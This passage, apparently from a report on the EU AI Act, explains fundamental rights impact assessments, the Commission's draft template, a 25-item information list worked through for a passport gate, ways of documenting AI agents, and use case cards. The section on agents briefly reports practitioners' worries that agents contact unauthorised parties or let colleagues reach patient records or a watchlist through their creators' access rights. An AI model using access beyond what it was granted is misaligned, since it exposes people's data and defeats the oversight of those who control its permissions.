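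The third route is the easiest to take by accident. Suppose the hospital cannot fund the CV tool, and a recruiter instead pastes 400 CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best 40. The chatbot's provider did not sell it as a recruitment system, so by adopting it for that purpose, the hospital has arguably made it a high-risk system and become its provider. The hospital would then have to write technical documentation, set up risk management and carry out a conformity assessment, in addition to the FRIA required of it as a deployer.

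The law is less clear if the system was already high-risk. The hospital might use its CV tool to choose which of its own nurses to promote, although the provider intended it only for new applicants. The Act's rule on repurposing does not apply, because it covers only systems that were not high-risk before. But the Act's definition of a substantial modification includes a change to the system that alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Adjusting the software to read staff appraisals would probably meet that definition, but if the hospital only uploads different documents, one could argue that it has not changed the system.

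Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must help the new one by supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. Oddly, this means a hospital that becomes a provider can demand much of the technical documentation, while one that uses a recruitment tool exactly as intended has no right to it.

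In practice, the right will often be of little use. The original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and a chatbot company can say so in its standard terms. The hospital would then have all the duties of a provider but little of the information it needs to fulfil them. It should therefore settle the system's purpose before describing the rest of the deployment, and check that purpose against both the instructions and the contract.

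### The Commission's draft template

Article 27(5) requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, to design the form. On 16 November 2026, the Commission published a draft that the office had developed with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). Its questions guide deployers through Article 27(1) in order. Unlike the EDPB's template for DPIAs, which is not compulsory, the finished version will have to be used by deployers to prepare the FRIA and send the results to the authority.

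A draft explanatory notice accompanies the form and gives guidance on which deployers need a FRIA, when they have to carry it out and how their duty relates to the provider's obligations. The last topic may be the most useful, because a hospital that receives vague instructions needs to know whether it can record that the provider did not supply the information and proceed.

Anyone can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The AI Office is also looking for deployers to test the template on one of their own systems, and gave them until 4 December 2026 to express interest. If too many apply, it may select cases to balance areas of use, types and sizes of organisation, and member states. Deployers had eighteen days to respond, which is short for a public body. Those that responded probably already have somebody working on the AI Act, so the test may underestimate how hard a small council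 will find the form.

The AI Office will later turn the adopted template into an automated tool on the AI Act Single Information Platform, the Commission's website for questions about the Act. The form must also let deployers refer to their DPIA or copy parts of it into the FRIA. The 2026 amendment replaced the rule that the FRIA "shall complement" the DPIA with this option.

Because the draft follows Article 27(1), its descriptive part has to cover the deployer's processes, the period and frequency of use, and the people affected. How much a deployer writes will depend on the wording of the questions. A separate FRIA questionnaire on the website of Dastra, a company that sells compliance software, shows how much the wording can matter. Its descriptive questions include the following:

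1. *What kind of deployer is the organisation?* The hospital answers that it is a public body. This settles whether Article 27 applies, but says nothing about the people at risk.
2. *In which specific process will it use the system?* The word "specific" helps, though "shortlisting nurses" would still pass. A better answer follows an application from its arrival to the rejection letter.
3. *What are the expected timeframe and frequency of use?* The hospital can answer with the length of its contract and the number of rounds. To show the scale, it has to add the number of applicants, which this question does not require.
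4. *Is it satisfied that it is a deployer and not a provider?* This is a useful check on Article 25, especially for the recruiter with the chatbot. A hospital that answers no has to explain, but one that wrongly answers yes does not.
5. *Is it satisfied that it is a deployer as identified by Article 27(1)?* Here the explanation follows a yes. The question partly repeats the first one, but it makes a private company consider whether it provides a public service.
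6. *Is it established or located in the European Union?* For the hospital, this takes one word. A foreign lender with customers in the EU would have to think harder.
7. *Has the provider supplied the information required under Article 13?* The hospital attaches the instructions for use. It could truthfully say yes and still lack the accuracy figures for foreign-trained nurses, because nobody has asked it to check the contents.
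8. *Has the provider carried out an earlier FRIA?* If so, the hospital attaches that too. It may save work, but it will describe the provider's idea of a typical customer.

A conscientious hospital could write a good description by answering these questions, but a hurried one could finish them in ten minutes, answering mostly yes or no and attaching two documents. The AI Office can reduce this difference by requiring facts that somebody could later check. For example, "How many low-scoring CVs does a recruiter read in each round?" is harder to answer without giving specifics than "Is there human oversight?"

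### The dispute over the form

In April 2025, long before the draft appeared, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) asked the Commission for meaningful public consultation on the template and for accompanying guidance. It wanted assessors to have expertise in fundamental rights or to get help from someone who does. It also asked the Commission to emphasize that the main purpose of a FRIA is to prevent violations, to base the method on human rights standards, and to require transparency and effective remedies.

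These demands reflect a worry that deployers will fill in the form and change nothing. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a report from a Spanish consumer federation, describes the FRIA as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting the template. This is accurate, since Article 27 leaves the deployer to describe its own system, judge its own risks and choose its own safeguards. The version of the Act that Parliament adopted in 2023 would have required most deployers to involve representatives of affected groups, give outside bodies six weeks to respond, and refrain from using the system if they could not find a way to mitigate the risks. The final law keeps participation only as a suggestion in a recital.

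Academics have tried to restore some of this through method. Mantelero, who criticises the Act on the same point, gives participation its own part in the 2026 advice note for researchers. Civil society groups have written their own instructions. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, from the Danish Institute for Human Rights and its partner, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), is tailored to public authorities. It divides the work into five phases and includes a questionnaire. ECNL's use of a questionnaire suggests that the critics object less to the format than to a form that a deployer can complete alone.

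Deployers have reasons to want a short questionnaire. A council with one compliance officer and a dozen AI systems will not hold workshops for each one. If the form is too long, the council may hire a consultant who has never met the people concerned, or have a chatbot write plausible answers. The banks' objection to copying out information they already hold also applies here, at least to banks that score borrowers. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected, and said they wanted to simplify it without lowering the level of protection. The Act describes the questionnaire as a way for deployers to comply "in a simplified manner".

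FRA contributed to the Commission's draft questionnaire. When it published its own study of high-risk AI in December 2025, its director, Sirpa Rautio, welcomed simpler regulation "but not at the expense of fundamental rights" (FRA, 2025).

The Commission has met some of the demands. It has drafted guidance and is consulting the public, but people can comment only on a form the AI Office has already designed, and ENNHRI had asked for consultation during development. The AI Office cannot meet all of the demands through a template. Article 27(5) empowers it only to help deployers comply with their existing obligations, so it probably cannot make a hospital hire a human rights expert or consult nurses. It could still include a question about whom the hospital consulted and what they said. A hospital that consulted nobody would then have to report that to a regulator in writing.

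Nobody can yet measure how much box-ticking there will be, because the duty has not begun, but experience with older methods gives the critics some support. In a comparison of four FRIA models, CECU (2025) praises the Dutch one for its guided process and strong culture of reflection, but warns that it can become superficial without facilitation. The Dutch model relies on a discussion among people from different disciplines, so the risk is probably greater with an online form that one person completes alone.

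How well the questionnaire works will also depend largely on whether anyone reads the completed forms. FRA wants the EU and its member states to give oversight authorities enough money, staff and technical support to supervise the use of AI effectively. An authority with two inspectors could receive thousands of FRIAs and read none of them, so a hospital that wrote only "recruitment of nursing staff" under point (a) would never learn that its description was inadequate.

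## A research list of what the assessor must know

Article 27 of the AI Act does not specify how much detail a deployer has to give about its processes and the people they affect. Pandit and Rintamäki looked for the answer elsewhere in the Act. Its provisions on data (Article 10), technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV), logs (Article 12), instructions for use (Article 13) and transparency (Article 50) all mention facts about an AI system that somebody has to record or pass on. Pandit and Rintamäki used these provisions to list 25 items an assessor needs to know, in six groups.

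The list is an interpretation of the law and has no legal force. The paper reports no trial in which a deployer tried to fill it in. In a companion paper, Rintamäki and Pandit leave a prototype questionnaire and experiments with organisations and authorities to future work. Nobody yet knows whether deployers can find the answers, or whether an assessor who has all 25 finds more risks than one who has ten.

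Their example is an automated passport gate. At a typical gate, a passenger puts a passport on a reader and looks into a camera, and the gate either opens or sends the passenger to an officer. The researchers give only a few details of their gate, so most of the details below are illustrative.

### Where the list fits into an assessment

Pandit and Rintamäki divide a FRIA into five stages:

1. The deployer works out whether it needs a FRIA at all.
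2. If it already has a DPIA, it can reuse the relevant parts. This stage is optional.
3. It gathers information about the system and uses it to identify risks, their consequences and possible safeguards.
4. It works out which fundamental rights those consequences affect, and how.
5. It notifies the market surveillance authority.

The 25 items belong to the third stage, but the deployer needs a good description from the start. Annex III classifies as high-risk the systems that border authorities use to detect, recognise or identify people, except those that verify travel documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) excludes from this category a gate that only checks whether a passport's chip is genuine, but includes live facial recognition that compares camera images with biometric templates in connected systems. The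 guidelines' border examples do not include a gate that compares a passenger's face only with the photograph in the passport.

Border police who wrote "the gate checks passports" could therefore conclude, perhaps wrongly, that they need no FRIA. The gate in this example also compares faces with templates in a border database, which would make it high-risk under the draft, non-binding guidelines.

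### The list filled in for the gate

Italics mark details from the paper. Everything else about the gate is illustrative. The article numbers refer to the AI Act as passed in 2024, before the 2026 amendments.

| Group | Item | Source | Passport gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purposes | Purpose of development | Art. 3(3) | Recognising staff at office entrances |
| | Purpose on the market | Art. 3(9) | *Automated passport control* |
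| | Purpose for which the data was collected | Art. 10(2)(b) | Visa applications, which supplied the training photographs |
| Involved entities | Provider and deployer, and who can change the system | Art. 13(3)(c) | A manufacturer, which controls updates, and the border police |
| | End-users | None cited | *An immigration officer who oversees the gate* |
| | AI subjects | None cited | *A passenger passing through* |
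| | How AI subjects encounter the system | AI Cards | Passengers choose the gate; people queuing behind them may also be on camera |
| | What end-users and AI subjects can check or change | AI Cards | The officer can overrule a refusal; the passenger can only try again |
| Involved data | Input | Art. 10(2)(b), 13(3)(b)(vi) | Live video, passport photograph, name, nationality, date of birth |
| | Processing | Art. 10(2)(c) | Measuring the face and comparing it with the passport and the database |
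| | Output, and whether it is profiling or a decision | None cited | A similarity score and a decision to open or refuse |
| | Data quality | Art. 10(2)(e) | Passport photographs up to ten years old |
| | Special categories of personal data | Art. 10(5) | Biometric data that identifies people |
| Deployment | Links to other systems | Annex IV(1)(b) | Border database and police watchlist |
| | Form of supply | Annex IV(1)(d) | Software built into the gate |
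| | Hardware and software | Art. 13(3)(e), Annex IV(1)(e) | Fixed camera, lamp, chip reader and a local computer |
| | User interface | Annex IV(1)(g) | One screen on which an officer watches eight gates |
| | Duration and frequency | Art. 27(1)(b) | Seven-year contract, 9,000 passengers a day |
| Provenance | Development, training and testing | Annex IV(2)(a) and (c) | A face-recognition model bought from another company and adapted |
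| | Datasheets on the training data | Annex IV(2)(d) | Photographs of adults, most of them with lighter skin |
| | Changes made by the provider | Annex IV(6) | A new version of the model last March |
| Operation | Expected outputs | Annex IV(2)(b) | The gate opens for 98.7% of genuine passengers |
| | Logic, assumptions and trade-offs | Annex IV(2)(b) | A stricter threshold stops more impostors and more genuine passengers |
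| | Planned changes | Art. 13(3)(c), Annex IV(2)(f) | The manufacturer adjusts the threshold every spring |
| | Suitability of the performance measures | Annex IV(4) | One average error rate for all passengers |

Some items have weaker support in the AI Act than others. The researchers cite no article for five items, and four of those concern people, so the list goes furthest beyond the Act where it covers end-users and passengers. Several data items rest on Article 10, which is about the datasets that providers use to train and test a system. Applying it to the pictures a gate takes every day is sensible but stretches the article's wording.

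A more practical difficulty is that nine items are based on Annex IV alone, which lists the contents of a file the deployer has no right to see. The police can find out some of these facts themselves, such as what appears on the officer's screen, but they cannot learn from inspecting the gate whose photographs the manufacturer used for training.

### Purposes, people and data

Distinguishing the three purposes is useful mainly because they can differ. Suppose the manufacturer developed its software to recognise office staff, who register with a fresh photograph and pass the same camera every morning. Airline passengers bring old photographs and may never have used the gate, so the police could learn little from good office results about how the software would perform at an airport. The purpose of data collection also matters, because people who gave a photograph for a visa probably did not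 expect a company to train software with it. Pandit and Rintamäki also read "intended purpose" as a combination of purpose, technical capability and field of use, an idea they take from AI Cards.

The list covers who the *involved entities* are and what each can do. An assessor needs to know which organisation can change the system, because that organisation will have to fix it. The list also classifies AI subjects by how they encounter the system, as active or passive, intended or unintended, and informed or uninformed. A passenger who reads the sign and steps up to the camera is active, intended and informed. A child in the queue behind may be none of these, and a notice on the gate will not help someone who doesn't know the camera has captured them.

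The assessor needs to know who can check or change an output in order to understand how mistakes get corrected. At this gate, only the officer can overrule a refusal. If the officer is watching eight gates at once, the assessor should ask how long a refused passenger waits before anyone checks the refusal.

The *data* items follow the information from the camera to the decision. Data quality matters because a ten-year-old photograph may no longer resemble its owner, especially after an illness or a gender transition. The assessor also has to establish whether the output is itself a decision. An officer who reads a similarity score can still use judgement, but a gate staying shut is already a decision, which stands at least until the officer arrives.

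### Deployment

The *links to other systems* show where an error can enter from outside. If a passenger shares a name and date of birth with someone on the police watchlist, the gate may stay shut even though it has recognised the face correctly. An assessor who examined only the face recognition would miss this, and the passenger could not tell which system had caused the problem. The links can also affect the legal position. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, AI systems whose joint outputs materially influence a decision about someone count as a single system, so the police could not escape the high-risk rules by buying the face recognition and the watchlist search separately.

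The *form of supply* is the way the provider delivers the system. Annex IV gives software built into hardware, downloads and APIs as examples. The risks depend on the form of supply, even if the passenger would see the same gate. With software built into the gate, photographs can stay at the airport, and the police might run the same version for years. If the manufacturer instead offered face recognition as an online service, the photographs would leave the airport, the manufacturer could replace the model overnight, and a broken connection could close every gate in the country at once.

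An assessor needs to know both the *hardware and software* the provider requires and what the deployer has installed. The manufacturer may specify lamps of a certain brightness, but the airport may have put the gates beside a window and switched off half the lamps. In poor light, a camera may record too little detail in darker faces. A camera fixed at a height for standing adults may miss a wheelchair user entirely. The manufacturer's accuracy figure will not include that person if its testers counted only completed scans.

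In the list, *user interface* means the interface for operating and managing the system, which at the gate is the officer's screen. It could show each refused passenger's live picture beside the passport photograph, so that the officer can compare them. A screen that shows only a red light and the words "no match" gives the officer little reason to doubt the machine. The item as worded does not cover the passenger's display, but the police should describe that too, because someone who sees only a red cross does not know whether to take off their glasses, try another gate or expect to be questioned.

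For *duration and frequency*, Rintamäki and Pandit point to an existing vocabulary. A duration can be endless, fixed or temporary, or can last until a certain time or event, and a frequency can be continuous, frequent, sporadic or a single use. These labels help software sort descriptions, but the assessor still needs the numbers, including how often the same person returns. A tourist might use the gate twice a year and a pilot 200 times, so even a small error rate is more likely to affect the pilot.

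The six groups have no separate item for the place or the number of people, but the researchers' list for the DPIA includes both. The police should add them from there. A refusal at a quiet regional airport might delay a passenger by two minutes, while the same refusal at a crowded hub could make them miss a connection.

### Provenance and operation

*Provenance* covers how the provider built the system and what it has changed since. This gate's manufacturer bought its face-recognition model from another company, so it may also know little about the training data. The datasheets would show that the training photographs were mostly of people with lighter skin and included no children, so the assessor would know to ask about passengers with darker skin and children. The history of changes shows whether old test results still apply.

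The items on *operation* cover why the system behaves as it does. For example, a passport gate accepts that a face and a photograph belong to the same person if their similarity score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but turns away more genuine passengers. The assessor should know who chose this balance between security and inconvenience, and why.

The suitability of the performance measures may be the most valuable item in the group. The manufacturer's 98.7% is an average over all passengers, so it can hide much worse performance for one group, as the CV tool's overall accuracy did for foreign-trained nurses. Annex IV requires the provider to explain why its measures are appropriate. A deployer can ask the provider for the same explanation before buying, even without access to the file.

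### What the deployer adds

For the third stage, Pandit and Rintamäki list further inputs, some of which repeat earlier items in more detail. The deployer records whether the system uses or produces personal data, how well it performs, and whether anyone can explain a result. Pandit and Rintamäki distinguish a technical explanation (how the system calculated the score) from an organisational one (which processes and information led to the outcome). A passenger who missed a flight would probably care more about the organisational explanation. Four other inputs depend heavily on the deployer's knowledge.

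*Purpose compatibility* is a yes-or-no answer to whether the deployer's purpose fits the provider's. If the manufacturer sells the gate for use by adults, and the police want to open it to families with children over eight, the answer is no, at least until the manufacturer extends the purpose. The researchers also want the deployer to record who made this judgement and when, which documents they used, and whether the system has changed since. This is sensible because a bare "yes" doesn't show how carefully anyone checked.

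The *categories of affected persons* build on the earlier items about people. The deployer notes whether each group has a relationship with the deployer, such as a contract, whether its members are vulnerable, and whether they can see the output, correct it or opt out. It also has to consider people the system excludes. At the gate, these could include travellers whose passports have no chip, wheelchair users who don't fit between the barriers, and passengers whose faces the software often fails to match. Some of them never appear in the gate's records because they go straight to the officer's desk. The police would have to watch the hall or talk to passengers to count them.

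*Degree of control* means what the deployer can do when something goes wrong. The border police can close a gate, but only the manufacturer can change the threshold. If the deployer cannot take a measure itself, the researchers want the deployer to find out whether the provider has built one in. Knowing this can keep an assessor from proposing safeguards that nobody at the airport can carry out.

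*Dependencies* are the resources the system needs to work, and whoever controls them. The gate needs electricity, a network connection, a database that the interior ministry runs, and a model from a company that the police have no contract with. In the paper's example, an electrical fault stops the gate from detecting passports, so passengers wait and an officer has to check the passports by hand. The assessor should find out whether enough officers are on duty to do this, since an airport that bought gates to save on staff may have no officer available.

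### How a lower accuracy becomes a question of rights

The list is useful only if the assessor can draw conclusions from the facts in it. Suppose the manufacturer's tests show that the gate wrongly refuses 1% of genuine passengers with lighter skin and 4% of those with darker skin. On a day with 8,000 passengers in the first group and 1,000 in the second, it wrongly turns away 80 people in the first group and 40 in the second. The overall error rate is 1.3%, which gives the figure of 98.7%.

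In the third stage, Pandit and Rintamäki provide short lists of possible risks, sources and consequences. The risk here is an incorrect output. Its source may be a component, because the training photographs were unbalanced and they count data as a component. The environment could also contribute if the hall is dark. For a passenger whom the gate fails to recognise because of racial or other biological characteristics, they name exclusion from the service, lost time and psychological distress as possible consequences.

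The assessor then has to decide whether these consequences are significant. A single three-minute wait probably isn't. But a pilot with darker skin who uses the gate 200 times a year can expect eight refusals, while a colleague with lighter skin can expect two. The researchers do not say how much delay or distress is significant, so two careful assessors could disagree.

If the consequences are significant, the fourth stage connects them to a right, here non-discrimination under Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The researchers suggest six overlapping ways to classify the impact. A right can be violated, prevented, limited, denied, unfulfilled or obstructed. If the passenger has no access to another system or a human officer, they think this can limit both non-discrimination and freedom of movement. If the situation is left unresolved, it can become a violation.

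Classifying a limitation helps identify a remedy. To end a limitation, the deployer must either remove its cause or offer an alternative without that limitation. The police could improve the lighting, keep an officer at a desk and ask the manufacturer to retrain the model.

The desk would solve exclusion, because everyone could enter the country, but some discrimination would remain. Passengers with darker skin would still be four times as likely to have a gate close in front of them and an officer call them over while other people watch. An assessor who checked only that a human alternative exists would miss this. The Commission also warns in its draft guidelines that outputs at a border can lead straight to extra screening, refusal of entry or detention, with little time or opportunity to object.

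The argument starts from the separate figures of 1% and 4%. If the police have only the average, they could fill in all 25 items without reaching Article 21.

### When staff choose the task each day

The gate is fairly easy to describe because it does the same job for every passenger. Suppose the border police also buy an *AI agent*, a system that plans and carries out a series of steps with tools such as email and databases, with little human involvement. Within three days, one officer has it summarise a meeting, another uses it to answer travellers' complaints, and a third tells it to rank the next day's passengers by who deserves a closer look. The police can still use much of the list to name the provider, describe the screen and ask about the training data, but four fields are harder to complete.

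The assessor must first know the system's purpose. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that agents are so adaptable that their context of use is difficult to determine in advance, while the AI Act tacitly assumes that people can draw clear limits around a system when they deploy it. A purpose stated as "helping staff with their work" would cover all three tasks, but only the ranking could send an innocent passenger to an interview room.

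The European Commission's draft guidelines deal with part of this problem. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the system counts as high-risk. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. This gives providers a reason to be specific, but a provider could accept the high-risk classification without knowing what the police do with the agent, including Wednesday's ranking.

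Frequency of use is no longer a good measure of the agent's effect on people. The police might report that staff use the agent 500 times a day, but if 499 of those uses are meeting summaries, that figure is almost useless for judging the effect on travellers. A single ranking of 9,000 passengers could affect more people than a year of summaries.

Outputs are hard to list because an agent can act as well as write. It might send a letter, alter a record or book an interview, and many such tasks have no agreed correct result from which to calculate an accuracy rate. An agent's performance can also depend on the setting, so its results in one office may be a poor guide to its results in another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine. By late 2025, an improved version was doing much better at Anthropic's own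 offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

Connected systems change as the agent works. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten practitioners who deal with AI governance in large companies. One feared that a company's agent might contact another firm's agent, which might have access to a fourth or fifth party that nobody had authorised. Others worried about permissions, because agents often run with the access rights of the person who created them. An interviewee in healthcare pointed out that a colleague without access to patient records could get to them through an agent made by someone with access. In the same way, an officer cleared for the watchlist could set up an agent, share it with the airport's information desk and give staff there access they should never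 have.

### Proposals for documenting agents

Researchers have begun to work on this, mostly from the provider's side. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, found no structured framework for documenting agents' components, intended uses and safety features, so they built a public database. Its successor, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), records 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents. It adds fields for how much the agent does on its own, when it needs approval, how to stop it and how it identifies itself to other systems.

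The autonomy field would be a useful addition to Pandit and Rintamäki's list. The index rates autonomy from 1, where the user directs the work, to 5, where the user only watches. Staufer and colleagues found that one product can cover much of this range, with ordinary chat at level 1 and a research mode at levels 3 to 5. A single level for the whole product would therefore be misleading, so the border police would have to give a level for each task.

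The index also shows how little a deployer can learn from public sources. Of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 were empty. The share was highest, at 66%, for agents that businesses use to automate their work, the kind an organisation like the border police is most likely to buy. The researchers relied on published information and correspondence and did not test the agents, so a provider may have done safety work that it never published. That work is of little use to the deployer unless the provider shares it.

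Even a complete entry would describe the product, not how a given customer uses it. The researchers recorded the most capable version a customer could easily set up, but a real customer might turn off half of its features. They call a deployed business agent a joint product of the platform and its customer, and note that neither side can fully see what the other contributed.

Elsayed and Jones's prototype *agent card*, a summary of one agent inside one organisation, comes closer to the deployer's needs. It names the agent's owner and developer, and lists its inputs, outputs, abilities, expected behaviour, level of autonomy, and the tools and other agents it works with. It also includes evidence that the agent has only the access it needs. They suggest adding a map of the agent's connections, so that staff can see what else would be affected if it failed, and generating the card automatically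 from the software the agent runs on. Automatic generation would help with connected systems, because nobody could keep such a record up to date by hand.

The two researchers work for Credo AI, which supplies AI governance services, and they report no test of the card. The card also has no field for affected persons, so the police could fill it in for the passenger-ranking agent without mentioning passengers.

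A provider that promises an "agent card" may mean only the file of that name used in A2A, a protocol through which agents communicate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this file describes for other software what an agent can do and how to connect to it. The file is of little use in an impact assessment.

In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that a provider should first draw up a full inventory of what the agent does outside its own software, where data goes, which systems it connects to and which people it affects. They also sort agents into nine kinds and link the actions of each kind to the laws that apply. For example, ranking job candidates falls under the high-risk rules, while summarising meeting notes brings only transparency duties. The inventory is meant for providers, but a deployer who knows what its staff do could complete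 much of it more accurately.

An inventory records what an agent can do, and the police also need to decide what it may do. *Policy Cards* (2025) makes this point about existing documentation: model cards and similar documents describe a system without setting binding rules for its use. The paper proposes adding such rules in a form that software can read. Combining a rule with an inventory for each task would give the border police something like this illustrative table:

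| Task | People affected | Output | Connected systems | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising meetings | Staff and anyone they discuss | A text for the officer who requested it | Calendar and shared files | Allowed, with read-only access |
| Answering complaints | Travellers who complained | A draft letter | Complaints records | An officer checks and sends every letter |
| Ranking passengers for extra checks | Everyone on the passenger list | A ranked list of names | Passenger data and watchlist | Not allowed unless a completed FRIA covers it |

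Each row has one purpose, a limited set of outputs and a frequency that somebody can count, so most of Pandit and Rintamäki's items are usable again. But the police have to write a new row whenever staff find a new use, and some staff won't report one. Access rights help, since an agent without a connection to the watchlist cannot search it, but an officer could still paste in a passenger list by hand. The police would discover this only from records of what staff had asked the agent to do. They should check that such records exist before buying, because Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 agents offered either no usage monitoring or only a notice when someone reached a usage limit.

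## Use case cards

The table for the border police has a row for each task and lists the people that task affects. In 2023, few published methods for documenting AI would have helped the police write it, because most dealt with datasets and models. Two comparisons from that year by researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, show how large the gap was.

*Documenting high-risk AI* (Hupont, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) checked six widely used documentation methods against 20 pieces of information that the proposed AI Act called for. Golpayegani and colleagues report that IBM's AI FactSheets covered the most, followed by model cards and an OECD framework. Most of the methods described data well, but those strongest on data, such as datasheets, did not cover the technical information that the Act required about the system itself.

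*The landscape of data and AI documentation approaches* (Micheli, Hupont and colleagues, 2023), the second and broader comparison, screened 2,237 papers and found 36 original methods. Half described only data, four only models, and 14 both. Developers were among the intended readers of 32 methods, while only six were meant for the people whose data a system uses or whom it affects. Most methods left out how people operate and oversee a system, what equipment it runs on and the context in which it works. For a passport gate, such a method would leave out the officer's screen, the camera and the crowded hall.

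Micheli and colleagues found papers by following citations to and from six influential ones, and they acknowledge that this probably missed some work, including documentation under the GDPR. The gap they describe is therefore in AI research. Organisations that wrote DPIAs had been describing the context of their processing since 2018.

In *Use case cards* (2024), Hupont, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a card that describes one use of an AI system. The card is mainly meant to help providers and policymakers work out the risk level of that use under the AI Act. None of the seven existing methods they reviewed recorded the type of product or whether the system was a safety component, and five left out the area of application. These three facts largely determine whether a use is high-risk. The researchers chose the comparison criteria themselves, so the comparison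 doesn't show that their card is better for other purposes.

### Drawing who does what

The card has a diagram and a table. The diagram follows the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation that engineers have used for more than 25 years to represent software in diagrams. In UML, a *use case* is something a person wants to achieve with a system, such as withdrawing money from a cash machine. The diagram shows who takes part and what the system does for them, but not how the software works internally.

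The researchers' main example is a scene narrator, a phone app for people with visual impairments. The person wears goggles connected to the phone and presses a button to take a picture. A synthetic voice then describes the scene, for instance that there are four people in the office and the one on the left is John. The diagram of this app has four kinds of element:

- The *system boundary* is a rectangle around the functions of the system. The researchers include only what leads to a spoken description and leave out routine functions such as installing the app.
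- *Actors* are stick figures outside the rectangle. Here they are the person with the visual impairment, the people nearby, and familiar people such as friends or carers. An actor can also be a device or another program.
- *Use cases* are ovals inside the rectangle. Blue ovals, an addition to standard UML, mark functions that use AI, such as identifying people. White ones mark ordinary software, such as registering a familiar person.
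- *Relationships* are lines and arrows. A plain line connects an actor to a use. An "include" arrow shows that describing the scene contains other functions, such as detecting people, and an "extend" arrow shows that identifying people adds something to detecting them.

Drawing the diagram can help the author include people they might otherwise forget. The researchers began with the person wearing the goggles and, as they worked, added the people nearby. An assessor could go further and note that the app presumably has to compare a stranger's face with John's to tell that the stranger is not John, so it processes the faces of people who never agreed to take part.

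The diagram is less useful for finding people a system excludes. Someone who cannot afford the goggles does not interact with the app, so the diagram has no line for them.

UML also suits a system with several uses, because one diagram can have several tables attached. The border police could draw their AI agent once, with an oval for each task, and write a separate table for the task of ranking passengers.

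### Filling in the table

The table adapts a widely used layout that the software engineer Alistair Cockburn published in 2001. The researchers recommend at most 100 words each for the context of use and the scope. Arranged under the card's headings, the scene narrator looks like this:

| Field | What it records | Scene narrator |
|---|---|---|
| Context of use | The conditions of normal use | The app is on the phone, and the person wears the goggles and has registered some familiar faces |
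| Scope | What the use delivers | A spoken description of objects, text and people |
| Sustainable Development Goals | United Nations goals to which the use contributes | Good health and well-being; reduced inequalities |
| Type of product | One of 20 types, 18 of which other EU product laws may cover | Software |
| Safety component | Yes or no | No, because the app assists people but has no safety function |
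| Application areas | One or more areas from a list | Social assistance; remote biometric identification |
| Primary actor | Whoever starts the use | The person with the visual impairment |
| Stakeholders and interests | Others with a stake in the use | People nearby, including those the person has registered |
| Trigger | The action that starts the use | Pressing the button to take a picture |
| Main course | The steps when all goes well | The app detects objects and people, reads text, recognises familiar faces and speaks |
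| Success condition | The result of a successful use | The person hears what is around them |
| Extensions | Where the steps can branch off | The picture is too poor to analyse |
| Failure protection | What happens if the use fails | The app asks for another picture |
| Open issues | Unsettled matters and foreseeable misuses | The app is only for people with visual impairments; the provider keeps no copies of the pictures and does not use them for marketing |

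The application areas determine the risk level in this example. Social assistance is not marked as high-risk on the researchers' list, but remote biometric identification is, and one high-risk area is enough to make the app high-risk. Hupont and colleagues conclude that a provider who wants to sell the app as low-risk should remove the face recognition. The app would then still mention four people but could not identify one of them as John. A provider who fills in the card early can weigh that loss before building the feature.

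A system that monitors drivers for drowsiness is high-risk for a different reason. Transport and mobility is not marked as high-risk on the list, but the system is part of a safety component of the car, so the answer in that field is yes.

This yes is only a warning sign. As the researchers explain, a system covered by the listed product laws is high-risk only if it needs a conformity assessment by an outside body, and the card has no field for that. The lists also omit prohibited practices. An earlier version of the method, in *Documenting use cases in the affective computing domain using Unified Modeling Language* (Hupont and Gómez, 2022), came with a list that included prohibited practices such as social scoring by public authorities. With the 2024 lists, someone describing a banned system might pick "other" and see nothing wrong.

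### Misuses and missing deployers

The 2022 paper gives the example of a smart camera that takes a picture only when everyone in front of it is smiling. The camera's table lists entertainment and leisure as the application area and states that nobody should use the camera to monitor or manipulate emotions, for instance at work. This has happened at an office in Beijing, which made employees smile at an AI camera to get through the front door or print documents. Hupont and Gómez argue that by including this statement, the provider keeps the camera out of the high-risk area of managing workers.

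That may be true for the provider, but it does not protect an employer who installs the camera at the entrance anyway. The employer might become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the camera's purpose. It might not be allowed to use the camera at all, because the final Act bans most systems that infer employees' emotions. A deployer should therefore read the open issues before buying and compare them with its planned use.

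A use case card can also omit the deployer. The researchers match UML's primary actor with the "user" in the proposed AI Act, which was the earlier term for the deployer, but the primary actor and the deployer are often different parties. The difference hardly matters for an app that someone uses privately. For the hospital's CV tool, however, the primary actor is the recruiter, and the hospital appears only if somebody lists it as a stakeholder.

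### The workshop

Hupont and colleagues developed the card in a two-day workshop with six participants. Two were policy experts at the European Commission with legal backgrounds and detailed knowledge of the AI Act, three were scientific officers at the Commission, and one was an outside expert on UML and user experience. After a three-hour tutorial on UML with three example systems, the group discussed whether UML could become a standard way to document AI uses, whether the diagram and table suited the Act, and whether the diagram and table would help people assess a system's risk level.

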